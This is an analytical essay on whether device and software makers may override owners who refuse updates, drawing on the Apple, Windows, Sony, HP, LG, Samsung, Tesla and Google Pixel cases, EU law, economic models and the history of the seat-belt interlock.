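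The notifications became more persistent, and one or two gave Oakley only two options, to update now or later that night. He could not find another way to close them, so he chose later that night. At first nothing happened. Then one night at 1:39 the Mac started the update, counted down sixty seconds while no one was in the room, and restarted. It shut down partway through and stayed off for more than five hours, missing two full backups due at 3:15 and 4:15. When Oakley switched it on in the morning, it finished the update, and he had lost no data.

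The Mac logged this as an update the user had requested for "tonight", not as an automatic one. Apple could therefore say that Oakley agreed, since he clicked the button, but the buttons only let him choose between updating now and updating later, so his click doesn't show whether he agreed. He had refused the update in his settings, which were better evidence of what he wanted. According to *Tricked Into Installing macOS Update*, on Michael Tsai's blog, a user could dismiss the notification by clicking its text and then closing the settings window that opened, but few people would guess that.

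Oakley called the episode deceit in a follow-up, The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025). He did not object to Apple encouraging people to update. He asked for a third button that postpones the update and a final confirmation that lets the owner pick a time after the nightly backup.

Windows 10 similarly kept users with an update waiting from shutting down or restarting without installing it. Gray et al. (2023), in *Windows 10*, list this restriction in a catalogue of deceptive designs.

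An Apple update could undo a refusal that had previously been in effect. According to OSXDaily's *PSA* (2025), installing macOS 15.4 or the matching iPhone update in April 2025 turned automatic updates back on for people who had turned them off. Owners who agreed to that one update lost their standing refusal of later ones.

### Safety as a stated reason

The prediction that makers will use a safety power for other ends can be checked against what they have done with it.

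| Update | Maker's stated reason | What owners lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony PlayStation 3, April 2010 | "Security concerns" | The option of running another operating system, such as Linux | A lawsuit, and a $3.75 million settlement approved in 2018 |
| HP printers, reported May 2023 | Protection from malware | The use of other makers' ink and some old HP cartridges | HP defended the block |
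| LG televisions, December 2025 | "Accessibility and convenience" | The ability to keep a Microsoft Copilot icon off the television | LG promised to let owners delete it |

Sony and HP presented their updates as security measures, and LG did not.

Sony sold the early PlayStation 3 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install a second operating system. Weeks before removing it in an update, the company said it would stay, according to OSNews' *Sony Does 180*. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) named no flaw and did not explain how the feature endangered anyone who used it. Owners would lose something they had paid for whether or not they installed the update. If they refused, they would lose online play and chat, along with any new games and films that required the update. If they accepted, they could no longer reach the files they had stored under the other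 system.

Owners sued within a month. Sony replied that its terms of service allowed the removal and that most buyers did not care about the feature. In 2011 a judge found that the owners had not shown that Sony had taken control or ownership of their property, and he dismissed the case later that year. In 2014 an appeals court revived only the claims about false advertising and unfair business practices, according to the owners' lawyers, Fisher, Pizzirusso and Fauth (2017), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Renewed Motion for Preliminary Approval*. The case survived because Sony had advertised the feature, not because the plaintiffs owned the consoles. Delta Air Lines has since made the more direct claim that an update it had not authorised was a trespass on its computers.

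The judge rejected a first settlement in January 2017, mainly because only about 11,300 people had filed claims, although about 10 million consoles had been sold. The second settlement offered each claimant up to $65. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, awarded the lawyers $1.25 million of the fund and recorded no admission of wrongdoing. It also ended any claim over whether Sony's terms let it remove features, so no court decided that question.

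HP calls its ink-blocking feature "dynamic security". The GNU Project, which is hostile to HP, says the company installed it remotely and that it also rejects old HP cartridges the company has declared "expired". Malware might be a reason to distrust other companies' cartridges, but it is a poor reason to reject HP's own, and HP makes money when people replace those. The GNU Project advises anyone whose printer still accepts other ink to disconnect it from the internet, though the printer will then stop getting security fixes too.

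LG's update put an icon for Microsoft's Copilot assistant on the home screen. Engadget's *LG quietly added an unremovable Microsoft Copilot app to TVs* (2025) reports that two staff members found it on their own televisions and could hide it but not remove it. LG said that the icon was only a shortcut to a website and that the microphone would not switch on without the customer's consent. The harm was slight, but until LG gave way, owners could do little except keep the television offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *LG TV users baffled by unremovable Microsoft Copilot installation*. Keeping it offline also cuts off software fixes.

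These three cases show that a maker can call a change "security" when it may be protecting its own business. They were picked because they went badly, so they don't show how often makers misuse updates.

### Two replies

Defenders of forced security updates can answer that makers should ship fixes separately from everything else, which would remove most of the grievances above. Nobody would have to accept a new operating system, an assistant or an ink policy to close a dangerous flaw, and a maker could force the fix but let the owner decide on the rest. EFF asked Microsoft for this separation in 2016, as Redmondmag's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Points to Windows 10 Privacy Missteps* (2016) reported.

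The maker decides what counts as a security fix. Apple said macOS 15.3.1, the version that installed itself on Oakley's Mac, contained important security fixes, but it did not list individual flaws. Some people who had turned off Apple's AI features also found them on again after updating, according to posts collected in *Archive for February 11, 2025* (2025), on Michael Tsai's blog. Separating security fixes from other changes would work only if outsiders could check the label, for instance by reading the code or comparing the program before and after.

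A second reply is that abuse by some makers does not show that every override is wrong. Some police officers misuse search warrants, but few people conclude that no search is ever justified. The logic is right, and the PlayStation case has no bearing on whether Microsoft should have forced the fix for Blaster.

The GNU Project answers that it has always objected to the standing power to override owners, rather than to particular overrides. Owners cannot inspect that power, and the next management may use it differently. But any system that automatically delivers fixes to willing owners also gives the maker the technical means to deliver other things to unwilling ones. Unless they abandon automatic updates or switch to free software, owners have to rely on rules requiring that settings work as described, that updates can be refused, and that the old version can be restored. Microsoft has moved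 in that direction by letting Windows 11 owners renew their pause on updates. The record of misuse is a good argument for such rules, but it does not by itself show that an owner's refusal must always be final.

### When the update is only a security fix

If independent researchers have confirmed that an update closes one flaw and changes nothing else, the fear of misuse gives an owner little reason to refuse it, though some reason to worry about the precedent it sets.

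The owner's knowledge matters even when an update is sound, because installing it can still cause harm. Oakley feared that his old Mac would not survive the process of updating, and a restart ends a week-long calculation. Hot patching would weaken this part of the case, since it needs no restart.

As the GNU Project makes it, the ownership claim also applies when a forced change is well meant or takes little from the owner. In 2019 the project noted that Apple had changed an app remotely to protect users from surveillance by third parties. It agreed that the change was not malicious but called that "a separate question". In 2021 it condemned Microsoft for removing Adobe's Flash player from Windows 10, although owners lost almost nothing because Adobe had already blocked Flash content from running.

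Many people will find that too strict, and few owners would want the surveillance back. But people may approve of these two cases because they guess that nearly every owner would have said yes if asked. That guess is reasonable for owners who have expressed no view, but it can't be made about someone who has said no. The two cases, however harmless, therefore give little support for overriding an explicit refusal.

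Ownership gives a weaker claim to refuse an update when the flaw endangers other people. A car's owner may not drive it on a public road without working brakes, and the owner of a computer that could spread a worm is in much the same position. Neither Purism nor the GNU Project explains why other people should bear that risk. Their argument is strongest where the previous one failed, with flaws that threaten only the owner's files and money.

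Even the GNU Project would let owners hand over some control in advance. It says people "might well decide" to let a security service they trust switch off programs it considers malicious, provided they choose the service and it deletes nothing. An owner could give a software maker the same permission for security fixes, and withdraw it later. If the maker installs a fix after that, it can't cite the earlier permission as justification. When nobody else is at risk, it has to defend hard paternalism, which means overriding a person's informed, voluntary choice for their own good.

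## Automatic by default, with a right to refuse or postpone

Some owners refuse updates for a reason, but many more never think about them. The middle position is meant to protect people who would never get round to updating, while letting those who object refuse or postpone.

### Why the default matters

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this kind of arrangement in 2003, calling it libertarian paternalism. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan but let them opt out, which steers them towards saving without forbidding anything. They argued that some steering is unavoidable because some outcome has to apply when people make no choice. Similarly, a new computer has to come with automatic updates either on or off.

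In the same year, the economist Colin Camerer and four co-authors proposed a test for such policies, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A policy passes if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does very little harm to people who don't. Automatic updates can pass only if owners can easily opt out, because an owner with a good reason to refuse would otherwise suffer the full harm.

Defaults work partly because changing a setting takes effort, and partly because people read the default as advice. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein measured the effect in an online experiment on organ donation, published in 2003. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% who remained donors when they had to opt out. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, which is close to the opt-out result. But the question was hypothetical, and updates can interrupt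 work, unlike signing up as a donor.

In the earlier example, an update cost three owners $4, $10 and $40. Each update prevented $16 of expected harm, $6 of it to the owner. Suppose the $4 owner never gets round to installing anything, and switching updates off takes $1 of effort. If updates are off by default, nobody installs them. If they are on by default, the $4 owner gets the update, for a gain of $12, and the $40 owner spends $1 to avoid it. The $10 owner also has reason to spend the $1. If that owner does, the total gain is $10. If not, it is $17, but the owner has paid $10 to avoid $6 of expected harm.

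So a default can benefit other people by installing updates that owners would have refused if they had been paying attention. That may be acceptable when the flaw endangers others, but if it threatens only the owner, the $10 owner is $4 worse off, and the maker's only defence is that this owner could easily have refused.

### Windows from 2015 to 2026

Users of Windows 8.1 could delay or reject individual updates, but in July 2015 the licence for Windows 10 made updates mandatory for home users (Darrow, 2015, *Listen up*). Microsoft said the change would keep customers secure and deliver "Windows as a service". Businesses could still switch off automatic updates so that their staff could test updates first.

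It is hard to justify that exemption by the risk to others, since an infected office computer can attack strangers as easily as one at home. Microsoft presumably expected businesses to use the choice more carefully than home users would. Some home users also had good reasons to wait, but no way to show it.

In 2019 Microsoft let home users pause updates for seven days at a time, up to five times in a row. After that, they had to install pending updates before they could pause again. According to *Microsoft will allow users to indefinitely pause updates in Windows 11* (Tom's Hardware), people reported forced restarts during meetings and games once the pause ran out.

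In March 2026, the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, promised in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) that users would be able to pause updates "for as long as you need". A month later, Microsoft began testing the new pause with volunteers. Aria Hanson, who announced the test in *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026), had read 7,621 user comments and found two persistent complaints: updates came at bad moments, and people had too little control over the timing.

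The test version also let people skip updates while setting up a new computer, unless the machine needed them to work. The power menu always offered a plain "Restart" and "Shut down" beside the options that install an update.

Microsoft began the general release of the new pause on 14 July 2026 and rolled it out gradually. At the end of that month, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) said many of the year's improvements would start reaching more PCs in the autumn, so some owners may have waited months for the pause. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5101650* (2026) reported that the update containing the pause was itself mandatory and installed even if the owner didn't check for updates.

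### How the 35-day pause works

The owner of a Windows computer can pause updates by picking an end date up to 35 days away in the Windows Update settings. Until then, according to Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows*, the computer does not download or install updates that might need a restart, and it does not restart by itself to finish one. Pausing also cancels any update already in progress.

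Owners can extend the pause as often as they like, but each new end date must fall within 35 days of the day they choose it. Someone who pauses on 1 September can choose any date up to 6 October. If they return on 20 September, they can extend the pause to 25 October at the latest, because unused days do not carry over. Pausing updates for a whole year takes at least eleven visits to the settings page.

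If the owner does nothing, the pause ends and the computer checks for, downloads and installs the latest updates. Microsoft says this keeps the device "secure and reliable", and notes that pausing does not permanently turn off automatic updates.

The pause covers only updates that might need a restart. New threat data for the built-in antivirus program normally doesn't need one, so it presumably still arrives. It is less clear whether the pause delays emergency fixes and critical drivers. Microsoft's instructions for the pause contain no exception for emergencies, so an emergency fix that needs a restart should wait like any other update. Microsoft does list both emergency fixes and critical drivers among the updates that install right away instead of waiting for the monthly restart, and it warns that Windows will not hold updates indefinitely, but those rules concern how Windows groups updates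 on a machine that is not paused.

The bigger limitation is that the pause applies to the whole monthly package. July's release fixed more than 500 security problems, by Windows Latest's count, but it also stopped people from setting up a picture password, which lets them sign in by drawing on a photograph. Existing users could keep theirs, but could not get it back if they removed it. Microsoft's *July 14, 2026—KB5101650 (OS Builds 26200.8875 and 26100.8875)* (2026) gives security as the reason, and its change log shows that Microsoft added this item on 5 August, three weeks after the release. An owner who wanted to avoid the change would have had to go without all the fixes and, before 5 August, learn about the change from another source.

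### More control in a year of faster attacks

Microsoft gave owners more freedom to refuse updates in the same year that attackers became much quicker to exploit new flaws. If forced updates had been as necessary as the company suggested in 2015, it should have tightened the rules instead.

The old limit protected machines less than it appears to, however. Blaster and Conficker both struck within 35 days of the fix, and the attackers of PaperCut's print servers needed only days. Any pause long enough to be useful to owners also gives a fast attacker enough time. Lifting the limit mainly adds risk from slower attacks, such as WannaCry, and from the flaws that accumulate on a machine whose owner keeps renewing the pause.

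Microsoft also gave people fewer reasons to refuse updates. It combined driver, firmware and other updates into one restart a month and worked on shortening installation. In the earlier example, the $10 owner would have no reason to decline an update that cost only $5. People who can postpone openly may also be less likely to switch updates off unofficially, as some did during the Windows 10 upgrade campaign.

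Whether the change has made Windows users less safe depends on how many of them repeatedly renew the pause. Microsoft gave no figure for this when it announced the change, and the number of user complaints doesn't measure it. The useful measure would be the share of home computers that go more than 35 days without a security fix, before and after July 2026. If that share barely changes, the mandatory policy took a good deal of control from owners for little extra safety.

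### What European law will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to other devices, including operating systems, browsers and routers, which it lists as important products. Where automatic security updates are applicable, makers must turn them on by default and ensure they install within an appropriate time. They must also notify users of available updates, give them a "clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism" and let them postpone updates temporarily. The product's instructions must explain how to turn automatic installation off.

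The Act's preamble also says that makers should let users approve the download and installation as a final step, but the binding requirements do not repeat this. They do require makers to deliver security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible". The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2021) had opposed mandatory separation under an earlier EU proposal, arguing that rules on updates should follow industry practice and reduce barriers to installing them.

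The duty to update automatically does not apply to components mainly built into other products, or where users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, as in professional networks and industrial plants where an update could interrupt operations. Makers of these products must still inform users about flaws and offer fixes without delay.

The main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). Products that reach the market before December 2027 are exempt from the main rules unless someone substantially modifies them later, so a television sold today may never have to offer an opt-out. In July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidance on questions including what counts as a substantial modification (*Commission publishes new guidance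 to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Windows pause may not be enough to comply with the Act, which requires both an opt-out and an option to postpone updates temporarily. A pause that always expires within 35 days looks like a postponement, and Microsoft distinguishes it from turning updates off. Regulators could decide that unlimited renewal counts as an opt-out, but under the ordinary meaning of the words, Microsoft would need to let home users turn updates off.

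### The abandoned ePrivacy clause

The ePrivacy Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in 2017, would have restricted access to people's devices without their consent. Installing an update involves such access. Freshfields' *EU's ePrivacy reforms inch forward* describes how the drafters allowed access without consent where it was necessary for a software update, subject to further restrictions. The version that EU governments agreed in 2021 specified those restrictions.

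| | Cyber Resilience Act | ePrivacy draft of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of the rule | Makers must provide automatic security updates | Makers may install security updates without consent |
| Notice | Users learn that an update is available | Users learn in advance of each installation |
| Refusal | Users can opt out or postpone | Users can turn off automatic installation or postpone |
| Privacy settings | Not covered in the update clause | The update may not change them |
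| Status | Main rules apply from December 2027 | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The two texts address opposite concerns, insecure products and intrusion, but set almost the same rules. Under both, the urgency of a flaw does not entitle a maker to install a security update that the user has refused.

The Commission gave up on the regulation in February 2025 because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy* (Foo, 2025) reports that governments had been unable to agree on cookies or how to detect child abuse material. The regulation's failure is therefore not evidence that anyone objected to the update clause.

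The same draft (Council of the European Union, 2021) did override refusals in one situation. When someone called the emergency services, the phone company had to reveal their number even if they had hidden it, and the phone's settings could not block its location. A person who calls an ambulance almost certainly wants it to find them, so the override serves the caller's own purpose, whereas an owner who has declined an update has given no sign of wanting it installed.

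### Charging for the right to refuse

Some economists accept that owners should be able to refuse updates but think they should pay to do so. August, August and Shin (2014), in *Designing user incentives for cybersecurity*, first proposed charging extra for control over updates, and described the surcharge as the price of putting other people at risk. They pointed out that many states require vaccinations for school and emissions tests for cars, and that their proposal was milder because anyone could still buy the right to refuse.

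In the example with three owners, a fee equal to the harm to others produces the same $18 net gain as the rebate. The fee for skipping an update would be $10, so the $10 owner installs it and the $40 owner pays and declines. The fee also compensates for the risk if the money goes to the people who bear it.

But a software company would set the fee to maximise its profit. August, Dao and Kim worked out the consequences in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*. In their model, buyers value a program differently and can patch it themselves, leave it unpatched or accept automatic updates. Buyers who patch it themselves bear a fixed cost. Automatic updates are less work, but a faulty one can do damage, especially to buyers who value the program more. Leaving the program unpatched exposes the buyer to attack, and part of that risk grows with the number of other unpatched users.

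In the simplest case, attacks are so likely that nobody would leave the program unpatched. In an invented example, buyers value the program at anything from $0 to $100, patching it themselves costs $40, and automatic updates cost $25 plus an expected loss of 20% of the program's value to the buyer. The model's formulas then give these results.

| | One price for everyone | Control sold separately |
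|---|---|---|
| Price with automatic updates | $27.50 | $27.50 |
| Price with control over updates | $27.50 | $30.00 |
| Who patches for themselves | Buyers who value it above $75 | Buyers who value it above $87.50 |
| Profit per 100 potential buyers | $945 | $977 |

In this case, people who accept automatic updates pay the same price as before, while those who want control pay $2.50 extra. To avoid the surcharge, buyers who value the program at between $75 and $87.50 switch from patching for themselves to automatic updates, even though this raises their expected losses. The company earns about 3% more, but nobody is more secure, because everyone was already installing the fixes, either automatically or manually.

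Charging for control reduces the number of unpatched machines when there are some to begin with, but mostly people short of money would give up the right to refuse. August and colleagues expected price-sensitive users to choose the automatic version. A hospital could pay to keep its old settings, while a student running a week-long calculation might not be able to. The fee also has no justification when a flaw threatens only the machine's owner.

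### Whether an expiring refusal is still a refusal

Critics of the middle position can object that friction is a form of coercion. If a maker asks often enough, hides the setting or lets every refusal expire, most people will eventually give in, and the maker can say they had a choice. Oakley's Mac updated itself after repeated notifications had worn him down.

Defenders of expiry dates can reply that owners keep the right to refuse as long as they can always renew a refusal. An owner who refused in September was deciding about the updates and work they had then, and may have forgotten the decision by spring. An expiry date prompts them to reconsider it. If renewing takes a minute and always works, anyone with a real reason to refuse can keep refusing, and people who no longer care get the fix.

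This reply is mostly right about the Windows pause. The owner chooses the end date on a calendar and can change it at any time. If the pause lapses and the computer updates, Microsoft is acting on the owner's silence, not overriding a refusal still in force. Renewing the pause is also a small burden compared with what the people who most need to refuse stand to lose. If the effort of each renewal is valued at $1, eleven renewals come to $11 a year, while the $40 owner loses $34 on every unwanted update.

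The reply is weaker for people who cannot renew the pause in time, such as an owner who is in hospital or who has left a computer at a field station running a two-month job. They may have meant their refusal to last until they came back, but Windows gives them no way to specify that. An owner who wants to refuse for good can only pause updates for 35 days, and Microsoft then treats the end of the pause as if the owner had no further objection. A maker that relies on silence in this way should also let owners turn automatic updates off until they choose to turn them back on, as the Cyber Resilience Act appears to require.

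## Overriding a user only to prevent injury

On a narrower view, a maker may override a user's refusal only to prevent bodily injury, and only with good evidence that the danger is serious and imminent. A phone maker may therefore disable a phone that could burn the person holding it, but nobody may force an update onto a home laptop for its owner's sake.

People can often earn back money or do without lost files, but they can't undo a death or a serious burn. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin relied on this difference in a 1972 essay defending a limited form of hard paternalism. He argued that rational people know they are sometimes careless or tempted, so they would agree in advance to some interference with their choices as a kind of insurance. They would agree most readily where a decision is dangerous and hard to reverse. Dworkin put the burden of proof on whoever interferes. He also held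 that if another method would achieve the same end without restricting liberty, society must use it, even at great expense.

Since 2016, several manufacturers have used software updates to limit batteries that might catch fire. These updates often protected owners who wanted to keep the product as it was.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, and within weeks some of the phones caught fire. On 15 September the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of a million of them. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* listed 92 American reports of overheating and 55 of property damage, including fires in cars and a garage. Many owners exchanged their phones for replacements with a different battery, but some of the replacements overheated too. Consumer Reports mentions an incident with one on a Southwest Airlines flight.

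On 13 October CPSC widened the recall to all 1.9 million phones. According to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), Samsung had by then received 96 reports of overheating, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. CPSC had listed 26 burns in September, so some of the early reports had presumably been discarded. Even so, about one phone in 20,000 had overheated within two months of the launch, and owners could not tell whether theirs would.

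CPSC told owners to switch the phone off at once. They could exchange it for a refund or another phone, and Samsung added $100 if they chose one of its other models. In early November, with nearly 85% of the phones returned, Samsung limited the battery charge on the rest to 60%, as Weiss (2016) reported. A month later, the share returned had passed 93%, and Samsung announced an update that would stop the remaining phones, fewer than 133,000, from charging or working as mobile devices. The announcement offered no way to opt out. Samsung wanted the phones back "regardless of the wishes of the phone's owners", according to eWEEK's *Samsung Galaxy Note7 Software Update to Disable Charging Entirely*.

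Verizon, the largest American carrier, at first refused to send the update, saying it posed an "added risk" to people with no other phone, who could not call an ambulance without it (Fortune, 2016). The other carriers chose dates between 27 December and 8 January, according to Android Authority. Verizon agreed within days to send the update, but delayed it so that customers could reach family and emergency services during the holidays (Verizon, 2016). It sent the update on 5 January, according to Android Authority's *Verizon to roll out Galaxy Note 7 battery killing update after all* (2016).

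A burning phone endangers whoever is nearby. CPSC chairman Elliot Kaye spoke of the risk to owners, their families and their property, and in October the US government banned the phone from aircraft. Most of the case for the update therefore comes from the harm principle.

Suppose instead that a Note 7 could hurt only its owner. Samsung did not know why the last 7% had kept their phones. Some may have missed the warnings or left the phone in a drawer, and a soft paternalist could disable those phones until the owners had heard about the fires. Others had presumably read the warnings and chosen to take the risk because they liked the phone. Only an argument like Dworkin's could justify disabling their phones, and it is weakest for someone with no other phone, because the update removes the danger of fire but adds the danger of having no phone.

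### Tesla's battery limits

Three parked Teslas caught fire in mainland China and Hong Kong within 48 days in the spring of 2019. The American car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later reviewed Tesla's response. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) describes a Model S that burned in a Shanghai parking garage about 75 minutes after fast charging to 96%, and another that burned in Hong Kong 74 minutes after fast charging. Both cars had mostly used fast chargers, which strain a battery. Tesla found no root cause, but suspected that small short circuits inside the cells could spread heat from one cell to the next.

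On 15 May, three days after the Hong Kong fire, Tesla released an update that lowered the maximum voltage of batteries with a history of frequent fast charging. A lower voltage means less stored energy, so these cars could not drive as far. The software went to about 62,000 older Model S cars in the United States, and the limit took effect in roughly 2,062 of them. Tesla also changed how every Model S handled fast charging when the battery was nearly full.

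Tesla told NHTSA that the voltage limit was a precaution while it investigated the fires. It had told Electrek, a news site that many owners read, that the goal was to "protect the battery and improve battery longevity". Owners had trouble telling whether the limit applied to their cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021) counts 52 complaints about lost range, but the limit was active in only 30 of the cars. David Rasmussen, who led the American lawsuit, saw his car's range fall from 247 miles to 217 after an update that his lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, call "mandated". Tesla refused to replace his battery under warranty.

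Later in 2019 Tesla found a less restrictive method. It released software designed to detect a short circuit months before it could cause a fire, and then raised the voltage limits in stages. By August 2021 about 80% of the affected cars had their full voltage back, and almost all the rest had at least 93%. A few cars got new batteries after the software raised an alarm. Under Dworkin's rule, Tesla should have used this approach from the start if it had been ready, because it identifies the dangerous batteries without restricting the others.

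NHTSA declined to open a defect investigation. No fire of this kind had happened in the United States, or anywhere since May 2019. Tesla's changes may have prevented some, but with only three earlier fires, it is hard to know. NHTSA also said it expects a formal recall report from any maker whose update reduces an unreasonable safety risk. Tesla should therefore have filed a report if the danger was serious enough to justify overriding owners. Otherwise, it had no safety justification for the override. Tesla could reply that it did not yet know how serious the danger was, and that a temporary limit was sensible while it found out. That is a fair defence of the first few weeks, but it does not justify telling owners that the change was about longevity.

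In the United States, Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million over 1,743 cars, or $625 per owner after legal fees, according to Green Car Reports. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Approval Order* (2022) overruled the one objector it discusses, who had spent about $10,000 on a larger battery and wanted the money or the full range back. Data from the car showed its maximum voltage was already back to 100%. Tesla admitted no wrongdoing.

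Norwegian owners, who complained of slower charging, did better. Thirty of them won 136,000 kroner each in 2021 because Tesla had not answered the claim, Electrek reported. Tesla obtained a retrial and lost again, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Pay $14,000 To Owners In Norway For Charging, Range Drop*. In a case involving 118 owners, an appeal court in 2024 awarded 50,000 kroner, about €4,300, to each of four lead plaintiffs. Tesla argued that the change improved safety and protected the battery. The court held that Tesla had gone too far because it had advertised the charging speed, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Appeals court orders Tesla to pay compensation*. Tesla then refused to pay the other owners. Norway's Supreme Court rejected its final appeal in April 2026, and 115 owners will share 5.75 million kroner, according to electrive's *Tesla must compensate Model S owners in Norway*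 (2026).

Legal scholars distinguish between property rules, under which nobody may take what is yours without your consent, and liability rules, under which someone may take it if they pay you. The Norwegian award works like a liability rule. That suits a safety override fairly well, because the maker can act before the next fire and pay the owners afterwards.

The fires in Shanghai and Hong Kong started more than an hour after charging, when the driver had probably left. Other people using the garage may have been in more danger than the owner, so the harm principle applies here at least as well as it does to the Note 7. The evidence, however, was much weaker. If only the owner had been at risk, Tesla could have explained its suspicion and let owners choose between accepting the limit and using fast charging less often.

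### Two Pixel phones

From 8 January 2025, Google sent all Pixel 4a phones an automatic update that reduced battery capacity and affected charging on some of them. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) gives the purpose as improving the "stability" of the battery's performance and does not mention fire. The affected phones had batteries from one supplier, Lishen, and their capacity fell by half, from 3,080 to 1,539 milliampere-hours, according to Notebookcheck. For a year, owners could claim a new battery or other compensation.

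The reason came out two months later, when Australia's consumer regulator published a recall notice. According to the notice, the update was meant to "mitigate the risk of overheating" (9to5Google, 2025). Android Authority reported that the notice also included a warning of fire and burns to a user. It included a reminder that consumer law might entitle owners to a remedy regardless of what Google offered, according to Officeworks' *Recall Google Pixel 4a* (2025). Google was more open with owners of two Fitbit watches, telling them that the batteries might overheat.

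Google said that phones without the update would remain usable for the time being, according to TechSpot's *Google's mandatory Pixel 4a update linked to overheating hazard*, so an owner might have avoided the update by keeping the phone offline. But before March, an owner who did this to avoid losing half the battery's capacity would have thought they were giving up some "stability", when they were giving up protection from fire. They could not have made an informed refusal. Google's vagueness probably also made owners less willing to install an update meant to keep them safe.

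Six months later Google handled the Pixel 6a better. Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2 July 2025) announced a "mandatory" update to reduce the risk of overheating. Every Pixel 6a would download it from 8 July and restart by itself, but its limits on the battery apply only to affected phones, and only after 400 charge cycles. Google sends a reminder at 375 cycles, about 25 days' notice for someone who uses a full charge every day. Replacing the battery removes the limits, and owners could claim a free replacement or, in some places, cash or a discount on another Pixel.

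The free battery offer expired on 8 July 2026, which was too early for some lightly used phones. Google suggested that owners who wanted a battery should wait until 400 cycles. If a phone had done 200 cycles when the update came out and used half a charge a day, its owner would get the reminder around 23 June 2026 and lose capacity around 12 August, five weeks after the offer expired. An owner who waited as Google suggested would have to pay for the repair.

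On its programme pages, Google gives no number of fires or injuries for either phone and tells owners they can keep charging as before. CPSC, by contrast, told Note 7 owners to switch their phones off immediately. If a Pixel is safe to charge, the danger hardly seems immediate enough to justify an exception meant for emergencies. Google could answer that the 6a is safe because the limits start before the battery becomes dangerous, which may be sound engineering, but outsiders can't check it without the figures.

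A phone that catches fire while charging overnight can kill a whole family, so the danger extends beyond the owner here too. For an owner who lives alone, the Pixel 4a update has very little justification, because Google published no evidence and did not name the danger. The Pixel 6a update is easier to defend because owners got a clear warning and could remove the limits by getting a free battery, though Google could still have asked them first.

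### The seat-belt interlock

Someone who drives without a seat belt mainly endangers themselves. The US government required cars built from August 1973 without automatic protection such as airbags to have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. The evidence that belts save lives was strong, and fastening one took a few seconds.

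Drivers hated the interlock. A dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and many owners disconnected the device or had a mechanic do it. A faulty interlock could also strand someone who urgently needed to drive to a hospital. Verizon saw a very similar danger in disabling a person's only phone.

Congress ended the requirement about fourteen months after it took effect. President Gerald Ford signed the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments on 27 October 1974. The amendments barred the regulator from requiring an interlock, or a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

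The ban still let states punish people who refused to wear belts. New York passed the first law requiring adults to wear them in 1984, and nearly every other state followed. Americans have mostly put up with the fines. A fine discourages refusal without preventing it, so a driver with an urgent reason can set off unbelted and pay later.

### Severity, evidence, notice and remedy

Most owners and carriers accepted Samsung's disabling of the Note 7, and Verizon's remaining objection was about timing. Tesla owners challenged the company's battery limits in court, and the Pixel 4a update led to a recall notice that contradicted Google's explanation.

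| Case | Possible injury | Evidence made public | What owners heard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 7 | Fire and burns | 96 reports of overheating, 13 of burns | Two recalls, then a 60% charging limit | Refund or another phone |
| Tesla | Fire | Three fires, no root cause | The update protects the battery | Payments after lawsuits |
| Pixel 4a | Fire and burns | No incident figures from Google | The update improves stability | New battery or compensation, for a year |
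| Pixel 6a | Overheating | No incident figures from Google | The update reduces overheating | New battery or compensation, for a year |
| Interlock | Death or injury in a crash | Extensive crash research | The car would not start | Fasten the belt |

The accepted battery update and the disputed ones all concerned fire, so severity doesn't explain why they were received differently. Samsung had stronger evidence, gave better notice, and let owners get their money back before it disabled anything. Tesla gave owners neither a clear reason nor an early remedy. A remedy alone isn't enough, since Pixel 4a owners had a year to claim a battery but Google didn't tell them why they might need one. Verizon's objection adds the condition that an override must not leave the owner in greater danger than before.

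The interlock is a counterexample, because the public rejected it even though it prevented serious injuries, the evidence was good, and drivers knew what it was for and could comply with it in seconds.

The size of the risk doesn't explain why. About 45,000 people died on American roads in 1974, or roughly 1 in 28,000 people every two months. In the two months after the Note 7 went on sale, Samsung received one report of a burn for every 146,000 phones. The comparison is rough, since belts prevent only some deaths and many of the dead were pedestrians. But driving without a belt was probably at least as dangerous as keeping a Note 7.

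Part of the explanation is that a phone can catch fire on a crowded plane and endanger other people. The number of people who objected also matters. More than 93% of Note 7 owners had already given up theirs, so the final update affected a small minority. Most American drivers in 1974 did not wear seat belts, and the interlock overrode them on every trip. Dworkin's defence depends on what people would agree to in advance, and these drivers had made it fairly clear that they would not agree to the interlock.

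Good evidence, clear notice and a fair remedy do not by themselves justify overriding an informed owner who is the only person at risk. They help the owner believe the warning, but an owner who believes it can still refuse. Google could have told Pixel 4a owners about the fire risk in January, limited the batteries by default, and let anyone who had read the warning lift the limit. The best reason not to offer that setting is to protect other people, since Google can't tell which owners live alone.

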